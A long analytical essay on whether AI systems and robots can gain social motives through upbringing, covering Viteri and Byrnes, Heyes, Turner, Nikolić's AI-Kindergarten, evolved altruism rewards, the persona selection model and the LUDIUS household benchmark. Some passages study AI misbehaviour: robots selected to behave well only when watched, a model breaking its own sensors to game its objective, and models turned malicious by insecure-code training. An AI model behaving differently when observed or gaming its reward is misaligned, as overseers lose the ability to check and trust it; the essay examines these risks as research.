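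Octopuses that dealt fairly with one another might still eat crabs. At most, the example shows that a species needs to treat its trading partners decently to build a civilisation. People have also already built the chip factories, so a robot can be very capable without first having had to treat partners decently. Viteri concedes something close to this. Because silicon is so fast, he expects AI to be able to destroy people before competition has made it nice, and he wants researchers to make it wise before it becomes powerful. He also admits he hasn't shown that large-scale cooperation brings human values with it, since a civilisation devoted to paperclips might coordinate superbly.

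### The exchange with Byrnes

*Nature < Nurture for AIs* describes an AI in a playgroup that "has to" learn to play well with peers. Byrnes replied in a comment that children don't have to. Some are awkward or introverted, some are psychopathic, and in most cultures no adult forces them to play together. He argued that an AI without a child's wish to play isn't having a human-like childhood, and that if the AI does have that wish, the essay has assumed something about its inborn motives.

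Viteri answered that play evolved because it is useful, and that it would be useful to a language model too, since playing with other models would help it predict the world they share. Byrnes objected that a model trained by prediction produces whatever output is most likely, whether or not it is useful. Viteri then described a different arrangement, in which the model would at each step receive an observation, adjust itself so that it could have predicted that observation better, and choose an action. He expected the model to favour actions that made its surroundings more predictable. Another commenter pointed out that the easiest way for the model to do that would be to break its own sensors.

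Byrnes offered a test case in which the letter A in some training text is followed by B and ten random characters 99.9% of the time, and by a long run of Cs the rest of the time. A model trained to predict the text would write B after A, but a model that acted to make its surroundings predictable would write C, because everything afterwards would be easy to predict. Viteri agreed about the model trained to predict text, but said that his arrangement would behave differently because it keeps actions separate from observations. He had already acknowledged that this was an empirical guess and could be wrong.

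The same comment introduced the chess program that lives with a family and learns only chess. Viteri replied that GPT-4 fits people's intuitive idea of an AI better than a chess program does. He later explained that GPT-4 can cope with many new environments, while the chess program would be helpless in most of them. Byrnes found the appeal to an intuitive idea circular, because that idea already assumes an AI that resembles a human in important ways. He did not object to an essay about one class of algorithm if the title said so.

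Viteri partly conceded the main point. He agreed that the programmer has to put something in, by shaping what he called the outer loop, and he added this to the essay. He used the term for the program that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions, not for the slow redesign of each new agent. He thinks this shaping can be "quite light-handed", as in his observe-and-act arrangement. He considers it heavy-handed to specify right and wrong in advance, and he counts Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written list of principles, as an example.

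As an example of the light-handed approach, Viteri proposed a "kindergarten phase" in which several language models exchange messages while each also trains on internet text. If a model lied or rambled, the others would stop writing to it, and it would lose information that could help it predict its own text. Viteri expects this to favour honest and efficient communicators. Byrnes replied that such models sound human because they have imitated human writing, and that children don't start out that way. People with no language to copy have invented their own, such as Nicaraguan Sign Language. Viteri suspected that networks starting from random settings could also invent a language if they first practised on mathematical puzzles and had a channel between them, but he had no experiment to show it.

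Finally, Byrnes imagined a machine that worked exactly like a sociopath's brain, in a human-like body, with a loving family and a place at school. He said it would grow up to be a sociopath, and Viteri agreed. Viteri then modified his claim to this:

there is a competence level α such that, for every agent with competence β ≥ α, nurture matters more than nature.

He didn't know where α lies, and said that "matters more" still needed a definition. Byrnes questioned the focus on competence, citing William Shockley, a brilliant physicist who started a successful company and was awful to everyone. Byrnes had also conceded that a child who can't move can still have a human childhood, and he called it "not a crazy hypothesis" that a machine trained to imitate many children would behave like one. But the modified claim may not cover a household robot, since a machine that clears tables could easily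 fall below α.

### Social skills as cultural gadgets

Psychology offers better evidence for the importance of upbringing. Heyes (2018), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, argues that imitation, theory of mind and language are "cognitive gadgets", mental mechanisms that children acquire through contact with other people. She compares them to reading. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for genes to have built brain mechanisms specialised for it, yet literate people have them. Learning to read therefore changes how people think as well as what they know, and Heyes thinks that learning from others also builds much of what looks like social instinct.

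A boy can copy men standing with their hands behind their backs even though he can't see his own hands, and it isn't obvious how his brain finds the matching movement. Heyes proposes that he has learned links between the sight of an action and the command that produces it. Children form these links by watching themselves move, by playing face to face with adults who copy their expressions, and by taking part in drills where everyone moves together.

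Training experiments support her theory. Adults don't usually imitate a robot's movements, but after briefly making matching movements as the robot moved, they imitated it as much as they imitated people. In other experiments, people who watched someone press a sequence of keys could reproduce it with the same fingers, but not with their thumbs or with their hands crossed. One would expect this if imitation depends on links between particular sights and particular movements. If newborns could imitate before they had formed such links, that would count against her theory, but the evidence that they can is disputed.

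Heyes's best evidence on theory of mind also comes from Nicaragua. One group of deaf people learned the sign language when it had very few signs for mental states, and a second group learned it after it had gained more. The first group was ten years older, so its members had had longer to reflect on their own minds and watch other people, but they were less likely to pass a test of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. She concludes that people learn about minds largely by talking about them.

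The main evidence against Heyes is that apes, and infants too young to talk, move their eyes as if they expect a person to act on a false belief. Heyes replies that these eye movements may come from a different, simpler mechanism. The philosopher Pierre Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, rejects her comparison of mind reading with literacy. Neuroscientists and Evangelical preachers may hold different theories of how the mind works, but both can attribute beliefs and desires to other people. Differences between cultures might likewise leave the basic ability unchanged. Heyes says the case is not yet conclusive.

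If she is right, a robot might learn to imitate and read minds from the culture around it. But children bring what she calls a genetic "starter kit" to that culture. Humans tolerate one another and seek social rewards more than their primate ancestors did. Babies also seem to enjoy events that their own actions bring about, and most of these events are other people's responses. From birth they track a face-like triangle of dark blobs for longer than the same triangle upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear similar artificial sounds. The kit also includes faster learning of associations and stronger control over impulses and attention.

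Some of the inherited traits that help children learn to cooperate belong to the adults who raise them. According to a British Society for the Philosophy of Science review of Heyes's book, humans are unusually tolerant of the young and engage with them emotionally. People might not be as patient with a robot that kept making the same mistake for years.

The kit at least applies to many skills. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023), which applies the theory to how people become teachers, lists foraging, tool use and language among the other skills the kit helps people learn. A robot builder might therefore need one kit rather than a separate module for each skill.

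In Heyes's account, the kit could help an infant learn to follow someone's gaze. The child starts with a preference for faces. Eye contact leads to social rewards more often than a glimpse of averted eyes does, and an adult who looks away after eye contact is often looking at something interesting. Reinforcement learning can build gaze-following from these experiences. But a robot with a face detector and no reward for smiles would gain nothing from the eye contact. Heyes therefore supports the upbringing view on social skill but is closer to Byrnes on social motive.

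### What the genome cannot specify

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that genes can't contain most of what people value. Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees but can't tell in advance where in the network its concept of a tree will form. The location of concepts in a brain is similarly hard to predict, which is Byrnes's symbol grounding problem. Genes can connect a detector for cute faces to the retina, whose output cells are in a predictable place. But they can't directly specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, suspecting a scam or considering cheating on a partner. By the same reasoning, they couldn't reward honesty as such.

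Genes could connect a circuit to the brain's concept of a person if every brain formed that concept in roughly the same place. Turner doubts that this happens, because the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit that grew to the usual place would not connect to the concept in their brains, and they would lack whatever concern for others depended on it. Turner first put the chance of evolution producing some other workaround below 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

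Two replies in the comments suggest that genes have more influence than this. One describes "proxy matching", in which a crude inborn detector picks out the right learned concept early on and that concept then takes over, as in Byrnes's gosling example. The other points out that animals could register states such as hunger long before they had complex brains, so genes could steer a modern brain through the sensations those older systems produce. Both replies weaken the suggestion that genes have no way to target a concept such as honesty or family, though neither requires genes to contain the finished concept.

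Turner concludes that the genome specifies fairly simple things, such as the brain's learning algorithms and rewards. Since people nearly always come to care about others, these must be enough when combined with experience. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to raise a robot, but it doesn't tell them what to build in. On the site TurnTrout, Turner still describes why people almost always care about each other as a "huge puzzle".

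The argument also doesn't show that robot makers face the same limit as genes, because engineers, unlike a genome, can inspect a network after it has learned. They can stop a robot after a year with a family, search its network for whatever represents honesty, and attach a reward to that representation. The search may fail or find the wrong thing, but they can try again.

### Proposals for raising machines

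Several groups have proposed giving machines something like a social childhood. At a conference in Tokyo, Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018) presented *From social interaction to ethical AI*, a research plan with a "developmental roadmap" by which a machine would reach ethical behaviour through social interaction.

The *Neuro- and Developmental- Inspired AI White Paper*, issued in March 2025 by the AI Horizons Institute at the University of Rochester, sets out a more detailed plan. An existing language model would act as a "surrogate parent" to a new one. During "wake" phases, the two would converse using words, images and other inputs, and the new model would store these conversations as memories of particular events. During "sleep" phases, it would turn those memories into general knowledge. For instance, it would form a concept of a strawberry after encountering many individual strawberries.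 Once it could communicate, it might also learn directly from people.

The new model would also have an artificial version of the orbitofrontal cortex. In humans, damage to this region can cause compulsive behaviour and a loss of sympathy. The artificial version would hold back behaviour that broke established norms, and it would have to learn new safety rules without losing the old ones. The institute argues that this architecture would not be enough without a social environment, citing monkeys and human orphans who grew up in isolation and had lasting social problems. Those monkeys and children had inherited social drives and still did badly, which is evidence that a social upbringing is necessary, but their cases don't show what it would do for a machine without those drives.

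In an appendix to the white paper, Rosengren, Heck and Kanan write that human infants "are not blank slates". They list preferences for faces and human voices, a drive to learn, and six systems of core knowledge, including attention to social partners. They ask whether engineers could build some of this in, and leave the question open. The surrogate parent is also a problem, because the institute would raise the new model using language models aligned by the usual method, which it calls a "band-aid". The white paper grew out of a preliminary funding proposal. It describes work the team wanted to do and contains no results from a model raised this way.

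The World Economic Forum's *When AI gets a body* (October 2025) combines two methods for teaching robots that live and work among people. In social reinforcement learning, a robot would adjust its behaviour in response to smiles, frowns, raised voices or people stepping away. In active teaching, people would demonstrate a task or pick the most suitable of several actions the robot suggested. The article contrasts human children with young chimpanzees, who take years to learn to crack nuts because no adult teaches them. A hospital robot could gradually learn a bedside manner, and a warehouse robot could learn to work better with the staff. The article doesn't describe any robot trained this way.

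Social reinforcement learning also needs more preparation than the article suggests. As with the shouting in the laundry example, the robot would learn nothing from frowns until somebody had made them lower its score. Designers can also choose the wrong signal. If the robot loses points whenever someone steps away from it, it may learn to spend its time with patients who can't get out of bed.

### How much must be in place first

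All of these writers assume that something is built in before upbringing begins. Viteri's approach needs a training loop, Heyes's account needs social motivation and a bias towards faces, and the World Economic Forum's robot needs a score for smiles. *A developmentally situated approach to teaching normative behavior to AI*, an earlier proposal, starts by observing that young children look for rules to follow, often too eagerly, because they have a strong inner motivation to behave like those around them. It treats that motivation as a foundation for teaching a machine ethical behaviour.

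A robot's built-in structure can be small and still decide how it turns out. The laundry robot's sympathy weight was a single number that any programmer could set, yet its sign decided whether the robot behaved considerately or spitefully. The amount of code written beforehand is therefore a poor guide to how much upbringing matters.

One way to define "matters more" is to raise different robots in different homes and compare the results. In this invented example, each figure is how often a robot passes the food when a child asks for it.

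| Robot's reward | Patient family | Harsh family |
|---|---|---|
| People's approval | 90% | 30% |
| Cleared plates | 20% | 20% |

Upbringing makes a difference of 60 percentage points to the robot that gains from approval and no difference to the other. A researcher who tested only approval-seeking robots would attribute the results entirely to upbringing, and one who tested both designs only in patient families would attribute them entirely to the reward. Viteri's claim would need to hold across the range of robots that people are likely to build, and none of the proposals for raising machines includes a comparison of both designs and upbringings.

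## The view that social training can shape the machine's inborn layer

Most proposals for raising machines would change a robot only during its own lifetime, and the next robot would start from the same place. Danko Nikolić, a neuroscientist then at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, wanted teaching to change the starting point too. In his method, AI-Kindergarten, contact with people would give robots the inheritance that children already have when they start kindergarten.

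### Teachers, playroom, stages and dreams

Nikolić (2015), in *Machines that Dream*, argued that engineers will never understand the brain well enough to write its learning rules by hand, and that trying out random rules, as evolution did, would take far too much computing. But evolution has already produced working rules, he argued, and their effects show in how people behave. A teacher who catches a falling child can show a robot what to do even though she can't state the rule she is following. In the abstract of a talk, *To create a strong AI, we'll have to create a gigantic AI-kindergarten* (2015), he described such teaching as a transfer of knowledge from the human genome to a machine "genome".

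For the transfer to work, lessons have to change more than a robot's memories. AI-Kindergarten would also change the robot's "machine genes", the rules that determine how it learns, whereas kindergarten changes a child's brain but not the child's genes.

Nikolić gives the fullest description in Sapien Labs' *Raising Robots in AI-Kindergarten*. Thousands or even millions of teachers around the world would spend many hours with the robots, following no set lessons and just responding as people do. The robots would then meet in a virtual playroom, exchange what they had learned, and go back to the teachers. After enough rounds, the resulting AI would combine what all the teachers had taught.

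The robots would also develop in stages, starting with the behavior of a fetus. They would twitch their limbs before moving them properly, and turn their cameras towards a light long before they drew a circle or an elephant. Nikolić would use biology and psychology to set the order of the stages, partly because he thinks a child's development closely follows the evolution of the species. Biologists gave up the strict version of that idea long ago, but the plan could use a different order.

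Between lessons the robots would sleep and "dream", running heavy computations that combine what they have learned. In one kind of dream, a robot would make up new events to help its own development, and in the other, whole lives to improve its genes.

In the Emerj interview *Welcome to AI Kindergarten, a Path to Machine Genomes*, Nikolić suggested starting with the behaviour of a bug or a worm. He didn't see how a robot could reach adult intelligence in less than about 20 years, since a baby needs that long even with all its genes in place. Most of his examples are about seeing and moving. He says the method would also shape motives, but he doesn't work through a case such as learning to share.

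Nikolić wants robots to have genes so that they can inherit something more general than another robot's memories. Engineers could copy the memory of one well-raised robot into the next thousand, but those robots would all start with memories of one family's kitchen and habits.

Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, tried to show that machines need this extra layer. In his scheme, genes set the rules by which a brain adapts, those rules shape the neural network, and the network acts on the world. A person therefore has three levels of adaptation, while a machine that learns by reinforcement has two. He estimated that the synapses of a human brain store 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and inferred that a brain that had stopped learning could tell apart only about 10¹⁵ situations. Yet people easily tell apart five-word English sentences of one common type, of which there are around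 2 × 10¹⁸. He concluded that the brain must do something a two-level machine can't.

The calculation fails because a system doesn't need a stored template for every input. A pocket calculator can add any two numbers of up to eight digits, about 10¹⁶ possible pairs, without storing any of the answers. An inherited layer may still be useful for other reasons, such as giving the system wants.

### The idea as a two-loop algorithm

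We can restate Nikolić's idea for social motives as an algorithm with two loops. Let θ (theta) be the settings of a robot's reward function, such as the laundry robot's sympathy weight *w* and a weight for approval.

1. Engineers build 1,000 robots, each with a slightly different θ.
2. In the inner loop, each robot lives among people and learns to get more of whatever its own θ rewards. Its θ stays fixed.
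3. People score the robot's whole lifetime, or the engineers measure how well the group around it did. Call this score F(θ).
4. In the outer loop, the engineers keep the θ with the highest score, make 1,000 slightly altered copies, and start again with robots that have no memories.

In symbols,

θ for the next generation = (the θ with the highest F) + small random changes

The robot learns from its own reward and never receives F. If considerate robots get better reports, *w* should rise over the generations without anyone having to work out the right weight beforehand. Byrnes can't yet say how to write a reward function that produces kindness, but engineers could search for one and let people judge the results.

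### What the search would cost

Suppose the search runs for 100 rounds, with 1,000 candidate settings in each round and 1,000 hours of human contact for each candidate. The total is

100 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 100,000,000 hours

A full-time teacher works about 2,000 hours a year, so this is a year's work for 50,000 teachers. But they couldn't finish it in a year, because each generation has to wait for the previous generation's scores. If teachers worked in shifts around the clock, 1,000 hours would take about six weeks and the whole search would take more than eleven years. In normal working hours, the search would take 50 years.

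One home per candidate is probably too few as well. A good θ could be rejected just because it was tested with a harsh family instead of a patient one. Trying each candidate in ten homes would raise the total to a billion hours.

The outer loop learns very little for all this effort. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates gives it about 10 bits, so 100 rounds give it about 1,000 bits, which might be enough to set a few dozen reward weights. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the human genome at about a billion bits. Turing also worried that reward and punishment convey too little information. His remedy was language, which would help here too, because teachers who explained their verdicts would tell the engineers much more than a score does.

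*REvolve* (2024) does something like this on a small scale. Human feedback determines the score of each reward function, and the language model GPT-4 uses the feedback to alter and combine the functions. One of the test problems is autonomous driving. People can judge a drive much faster than they can raise a robot, but they can't learn from it how a robot treats a family it has known for months.

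### What simulated people would save and lose

Using simulated people would remove most of the time and effort that training with real people takes. A program can run a thousand lifetimes at once, faster than real time, and Nikolić's second kind of dreaming already involves made-up lives. The risk is that the outer loop will select robots that suit the simulation rather than real people.

Language models are the obvious stand-ins for people. *CoopEval* (2026) tested current ones in four social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. Without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, such as repeated play or reputation, every model defaulted to the selfish choice, in most cases 100% of the time. Hardly any of their answers mentioned trust or the common good. A robot trained with such models might need a θ that makes it suspicious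 of others to do well. Researchers could instruct the models to act more kindly, but they would then be choosing the behaviour that the robot was supposed to learn about from people.

A long search will also find mistakes in the simulation. If a simulated toddler stops crying whenever the robot stands in a certain corner, one of 100,000 robots will probably discover this, and its θ may score highest in that round.

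Engineers could compromise by searching in simulation and sending only the finalists to real families. Teaching twenty finalists for 1,000 hours each would take ten teachers one year. The families could reject a bad θ but couldn't recover a good one discarded during the simulated search.

### Evolving a reward for altruism

Researchers at DeepMind have run the two loops using only simulated agents. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used two games in which five players collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which brings no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who quickly pick them all stop any more from growing.

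Each agent learned from the apples it collected, minus any penalties, plus an inner reward:

total reward = own apples − penalties + u(recent rewards of all five players)

A neural network with only 14 adjustable numbers calculated u. Those numbers were the θ that evolved. In the inner loop, the agents learned to play, while the outer loop copied and altered the more successful networks.

Agents without an inner reward scored a total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Giving each agent its own inner reward, and judging that reward by the agent's own score, made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. An agent whose inner reward favors cleaning loses apples to companions that don't clean, so its θ is copied less often.

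Cooperation appeared when all five players in a game shared the same inner reward and the outer loop scored that reward by the group's total. Under this scoring, an inner reward that made agents clean raised its own score. These agents did as well as agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality, even though their partners were chosen at random. Matching cooperative agents with one another also worked, but this requires a reliable sign of which agents are cooperative. For robots, an outer loop that scores each robot's own success may therefore produce selfish robots, however social their training.

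In Cleanup, the evolved network seems to have rewarded each player when other players were rewarded, much like the laundry robot's sympathy weight. The network for Harvest was more complicated, perhaps because players also had to stop one another from taking too much. A θ that evolves in one kind of household may therefore be wrong for another.

This is the best evidence for the view that an outer loop can produce a social motive. But the programmers had given every agent an exact reading of the others' rewards, so evolution only had to shape how the agents responded to it. The hardest problem Byrnes raises is how a brain gets such a reading at all. Wang and colleagues suggested trying noisier signals next, such as smiles and frowns. Eight years later, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) examines cooperation among agents that can't observe one another's rewards.

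Other recent work replaces random changes with informed guesses. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), a language model writes reward functions for cooperating agents, using measurements of which actions a reward encourages and how it assigns credit for cooperation. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an AI agent runs the outer loop, searching for programs that cooperate in social dilemmas. If good guesses cut the search to 10 rounds of 10 candidates, the human contact needed would fall to 100,000 hours, or the work of 50 teachers for a year. So far, this work has also used simulated agents rather than families.

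### The genomic bottleneck

Nikolić's machine genes would cover much more than a few reward weights. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues have tested a way to pass on wiring. They estimate that listing every connection in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, about a million times more than the genome holds. Because of this mismatch, known as the genomic bottleneck, genes must supply compact rules for wiring.

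The method uses two networks. The small one acts as the genome. It takes the labels of two artificial neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair wires up a large network. The large network trains on a task for a while. The small network then learns to reproduce the improved connections as closely as it can, and it wires up the next large network.

A genome of 1,973 numbers produced a network of 636,010 numbers that classified 94% of handwritten digits correctly before any training of its own. An ordinary network started at 10% and reached 98% after training. The outer loop gets far more information from each lifetime than a single score would provide, because it has access to every connection the learner changed. Robots, unlike animals, could pass on what they learn in this way, which would make Nikolić's plan much easier to carry out.

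The method also gives some support to the idea of inheriting something more compact than memories. A simulated cheetah rewarded for running forwards often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back. Cheetahs that started from a compressed genome ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, these cheetahs adapted much faster than cheetahs that started with an exact copy of the full trained network, which first had to unlearn these habits.

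But the genome mostly passed on skill, not a better way of learning. In the image tests, the inherited networks started ahead and then improved at the usual rate. A genome from the digit task slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. None of the tasks was social either. A robot rewarded for clearing plates would pass on its skill at clearing them, but its descendants would pay no more attention to whether the brother had finished eating.

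*Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) had already come closer to Nikolić's three levels. Its evolved genome sets the starting strength of each connection and how readily experience can change it. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues used a genome network to generate the links between the modules of a larger network. They added a module each time the network mastered a task, much as Nikolić's robots would move up a stage. Their tasks tested memory for strings of ones and zeros.

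### The robot kindergarten in Beijing

On 1 September 2026, a "robot kindergarten" opened in a former steelworks in Beijing. Tashan Technology, which makes touch sensors, set it up with Openmind, Richard Sutton's research group. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning. The kindergarten trains robots in touch and movement, not social motives.

*'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* (Zhang, 2026) describes robots that try a movement, get physical feedback and adjust. A robot that walks into a wall, for example, records the collision and tries again. China Economic Net's *Turing laureate Sutton, Chinese sensor maker open robot 'kindergarten' in Beijing* (2026) reports that a small spider-like robot learned to walk in "maybe 40 minutes" when it was rewarded only for moving forward. Kris De Asis of Openmind called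 this a very specific case. The project also relies on some built-in protective reflexes, which engineers wrote by hand and which are triggered by touch and temperature sensors.

Human operators remotely controlled the roughly ten robots that ran, walked and waved during the media tour of Beijing's robot kindergarten, so the waving isn't evidence that the robots had learned anything about people. People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026) lists the first goals as longer running time, less damage and robots that charge themselves, with cooperation among several agents last among the later aims. The kindergarten may make robots sturdy enough for the long upbringing that AI-Kindergarten would need, but it doesn't test whether an upbringing can change their motives.

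### Has anyone built AI-Kindergarten?

No one appears to have put the full method into practice. VICE's *Kindergarten for Robots Is a Lot Like Kindergarten for Kids* described the machine genome as "just a theory" at the time. Nikolić's web page, *AI-Kindergarten*, lists the method as "patent pending" and the theory of knowledge transfer as "upcoming". In a later interview, *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research. Q&A with Danko Nikolić*, he says the method can support up to four levels of adaptation. For the level that changes how a machine learns, he names one mechanism, Guided Transfer Learning, which his company, Robots Go Mental, has developed.

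Li, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) explain how guided transfer learning works in *Using Guided Transfer Learning to Predispose AI Agent to Learn Efficiently*. Copies of a network, called scouts, first train on easy problems, and the method records how much each connection changes. Connections that changed a lot can still change easily in later training, while the others become harder to change. In an earlier test, networks prepared this way were two to three times as accurate as unprepared ones at recognising written characters from a single example. Li and colleagues applied the method to gene activity in mice to distinguish those that had flown in space from those that had stayed on the ground.

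This example shows that experience can shape how a later learner learns, so part of Nikolić's idea has been implemented. However, the scouts had no teachers or playmates, and they passed on a readiness to learn from certain data but no social motive.

### Would the method produce safe AI?

Nikolić wrote that AI-Kindergarten, "by its very nature, produces safe AI". People would give feedback at every stage, so he expected the machine to develop exactly the motives and instincts that its makers wanted, much as breeders have made dogs friendly.

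The outer loop can select only for what affects the score. Suppose that 1% of the first robots behave well only when watched, and that they score 5% higher than the others because they get more work done when alone. If each kind multiplies in proportion to its score, the odds that a robot is deceptive grow by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, over 100 rounds. Deceptive robots then make up 57% of the population, although no teacher ever preferred deception. If surprise checks made them score 5% lower than the others instead, they would almost disappear. Feedback alone therefore doesn't guarantee safety, which depends on how well the teachers check.

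Even good behaviour that is the same in private can have several motives. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes agents that play a version of Cleanup and care about their reputation. They contribute to the cleaning, but their inner reward is never positive, so they don't have a pure taste for altruism. An outer loop that scored only the cleaning might not distinguish them from agents that gain when others eat. The difference would probably matter once nobody could see who had cleaned.

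This also weakens Nikolić's starting point, that behaviour reveals what the genome encodes. A teacher may comfort a crying child out of sympathy, or because the head of the school is watching. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tries to infer each agent's own wants and level of altruism from its behaviour. To do so, it assumes that agents know one another's wants and are equally altruistic towards everyone, but children with a best friend care more about that friend than about others. And a million teachers who respond "in their human ways" would include some bullies, whose behaviour also reflects human drives.

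Engineers could score a machine on what happens to people instead of on whether they approve. Outcomes are harder to fake than approval, but somebody has to decide which people and which outcomes count. Wang and colleagues evolved agents to benefit a group of five, and nothing in the score protected anyone outside the group. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, changing the measure of the group's welfare led to different kinds of cooperation.

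Compression might remove some bad habits, as it did with the tumbling cheetahs. But "behave when someone is watching" is a short rule that could easily survive compression. Engineers would want to look inside a robot to see whether it had inherited that rule or a real aversion to harming people. Nikolić argues for the method on the grounds that nobody can understand the rules well enough to write them. If so, engineers may not be able to recognise them either.

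## The view that human records already carry the skills

Nikolić wanted up to a million teachers to show robots how people behave. People have already recorded a great deal of their behaviour in novels, letters, forum arguments, films and home videos. Everyone who made those records had human genes and some kind of upbringing, so the records show behaviour that both helped produce, such as how people apologise or keep a birthday surprise secret. A model trained on enough of these records may acquire cooperative skills without instincts or a childhood, though it would still depend indirectly on human inheritance.

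Engineers can already use such models to control robots. A vision-language model, which learns from images and text, can interpret a scene, speak and choose what the robot does next. In a household social skills test published in November 2026, the best model passed more than 80% of the episodes.

### From predicting people to acting like one

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two main stages in training the AI assistants made by companies such as Anthropic. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning. The paper gives the example of a story, completed by a Claude model, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda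 doesn't know.

A pretrained model can continue a bully's lines as well as a friend's. In the second stage, post-training, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, then make the model more likely to give helpful and accurate responses and less likely to give harmful ones. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one character from the many the model can already portray.

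Byrnes agrees that most of the ability comes from the first stage, pretraining. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that has learned to expect the letter "a" in some context will output "a" there. Human brains can't do this, because predicting a sound is separate from moving the mouth to make it. People copy others when they want to, so someone may take up skateboarding after a friend they admire does, and avoid it if someone they despise does it. A pretrained model copies both kinds of people, and its copying doesn't depend on a desire to be like them.

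Byrnes uses made-up odds of a model producing a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much each stage of training contributes. The odds are 1 in 10⁵⁰ before any training, 1 in 1,000 after pretraining, 1 in 100 after feedback on the model's responses, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the odds improve. If social skill works the same way, feedback mainly brings out skills that the model already has.

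This affects what a model learns from correction. Marks and colleagues compare it with praising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play. Similarly, when researchers trained models to write insecure computer code that the users in the training examples hadn't asked for, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the users had asked for insecure code. A family that rewarded its robot for comforting lies might therefore strengthen a character that lies about other things too. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

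The records also contain many stories in which machines are villains. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. A builder who relies on human records therefore still has to choose which ones to use.

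### The "I'm hungry" objection

In the exchange with Viteri, Byrnes imagined a model that watches a family through a video camera and learns to predict the next moment. When the mother says "How are" and presses a button, the model finishes her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?" It has learned to produce the mother's words, although it is supposed to be the child.

This is why Byrnes expected such a model to say "I'm hungry" on other people's behalf and ignore any hunger signal of its own. A child, by contrast, says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry herself, and animals eat when hungry even if they have never seen another animal eat.

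Finished assistants sometimes make this kind of mistake. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such statements to the human characters in the pretraining text.

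The reply to Byrnes is that later training can use examples recorded from the machine's own point of view. For example, a robot's battery might be low in 500 of 10,000 recorded decisions. If the robot went to its charger in 480 of those cases and in 20 of the other 9,500, a model that ignores the battery can only predict a 5% chance of charging every time. A model that uses the battery reading can predict 96% when the battery is low and about 0.2% when it isn't. The battery reading was useless for predicting the family's behavior, but it is now the best guide to what the robot should do, so the model will learn to use it.

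This answers the claim that such a model must ignore its own internal signals. However, the model learned to charge because the robot in the examples did, and nothing in its training makes a low battery unpleasant. If the recorded robot had always let its battery run out, the model would have learned to do the same.

### Six simulated weeks

In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models could behave well as household robots. They built six simulated weeks of home life, with 750 scored episodes and another 210 that only provide background. Three of the weeks have 150 scored episodes each and follow an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The other three have 100 each and focus on situations with several people, safety, and the customs of a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year.

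The episodes cover 15 skills taken from research in psychology, sociology and cognitive science. In one test of understanding what people mean, a resident says "It's arctic here" and the robot should turn on the heating. Theory of mind includes knowing that someone who was out when an apple was thrown away doesn't know it's gone. Repair requires the robot to stop or change what it is doing when the person changes their mind. Other skills include taking turns in conversation, sharing a task, keeping secrets and admitting what the robot can't do.

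At each step, the model receives a 360-degree picture from the robot's head, the names of any faces it recognises, and what people have just said. It then chooses commands such as speaking, walking to someone or handing over an object. A second language model plays the residents, mostly by choosing from prewritten reactions. Most episodes last two to four simulated minutes.

Where possible, a program checks what happened and decides whether the robot passes. In one episode, Margaret asks for "my usual bowl". Earlier in the week she called the blue bowl her usual one and her husband Arthur said the same of the green one, so the robot passes if Margaret is holding the blue bowl at the end. These checks alone decide 272 of the 450 episodes in the three ordinary households.

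Another language model judges episodes that depend on what the robot says. In one episode, Theo asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, Aria. When she asks about it, the robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. Three people independently scored 50 items from the judge's checklists, and the judge agreed with the majority on 46.

The judge rates emotional support from 1 to 7, and a 5 passes. When Aria was ready to give up on her honeymoon because every route used up the first evening, one robot scored 4 for calling this frustrating and then offering three workarounds. Another scored 5 for acknowledging that the evening was a real loss and letting her decide what to do next.

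### Scores, and the trouble with several people

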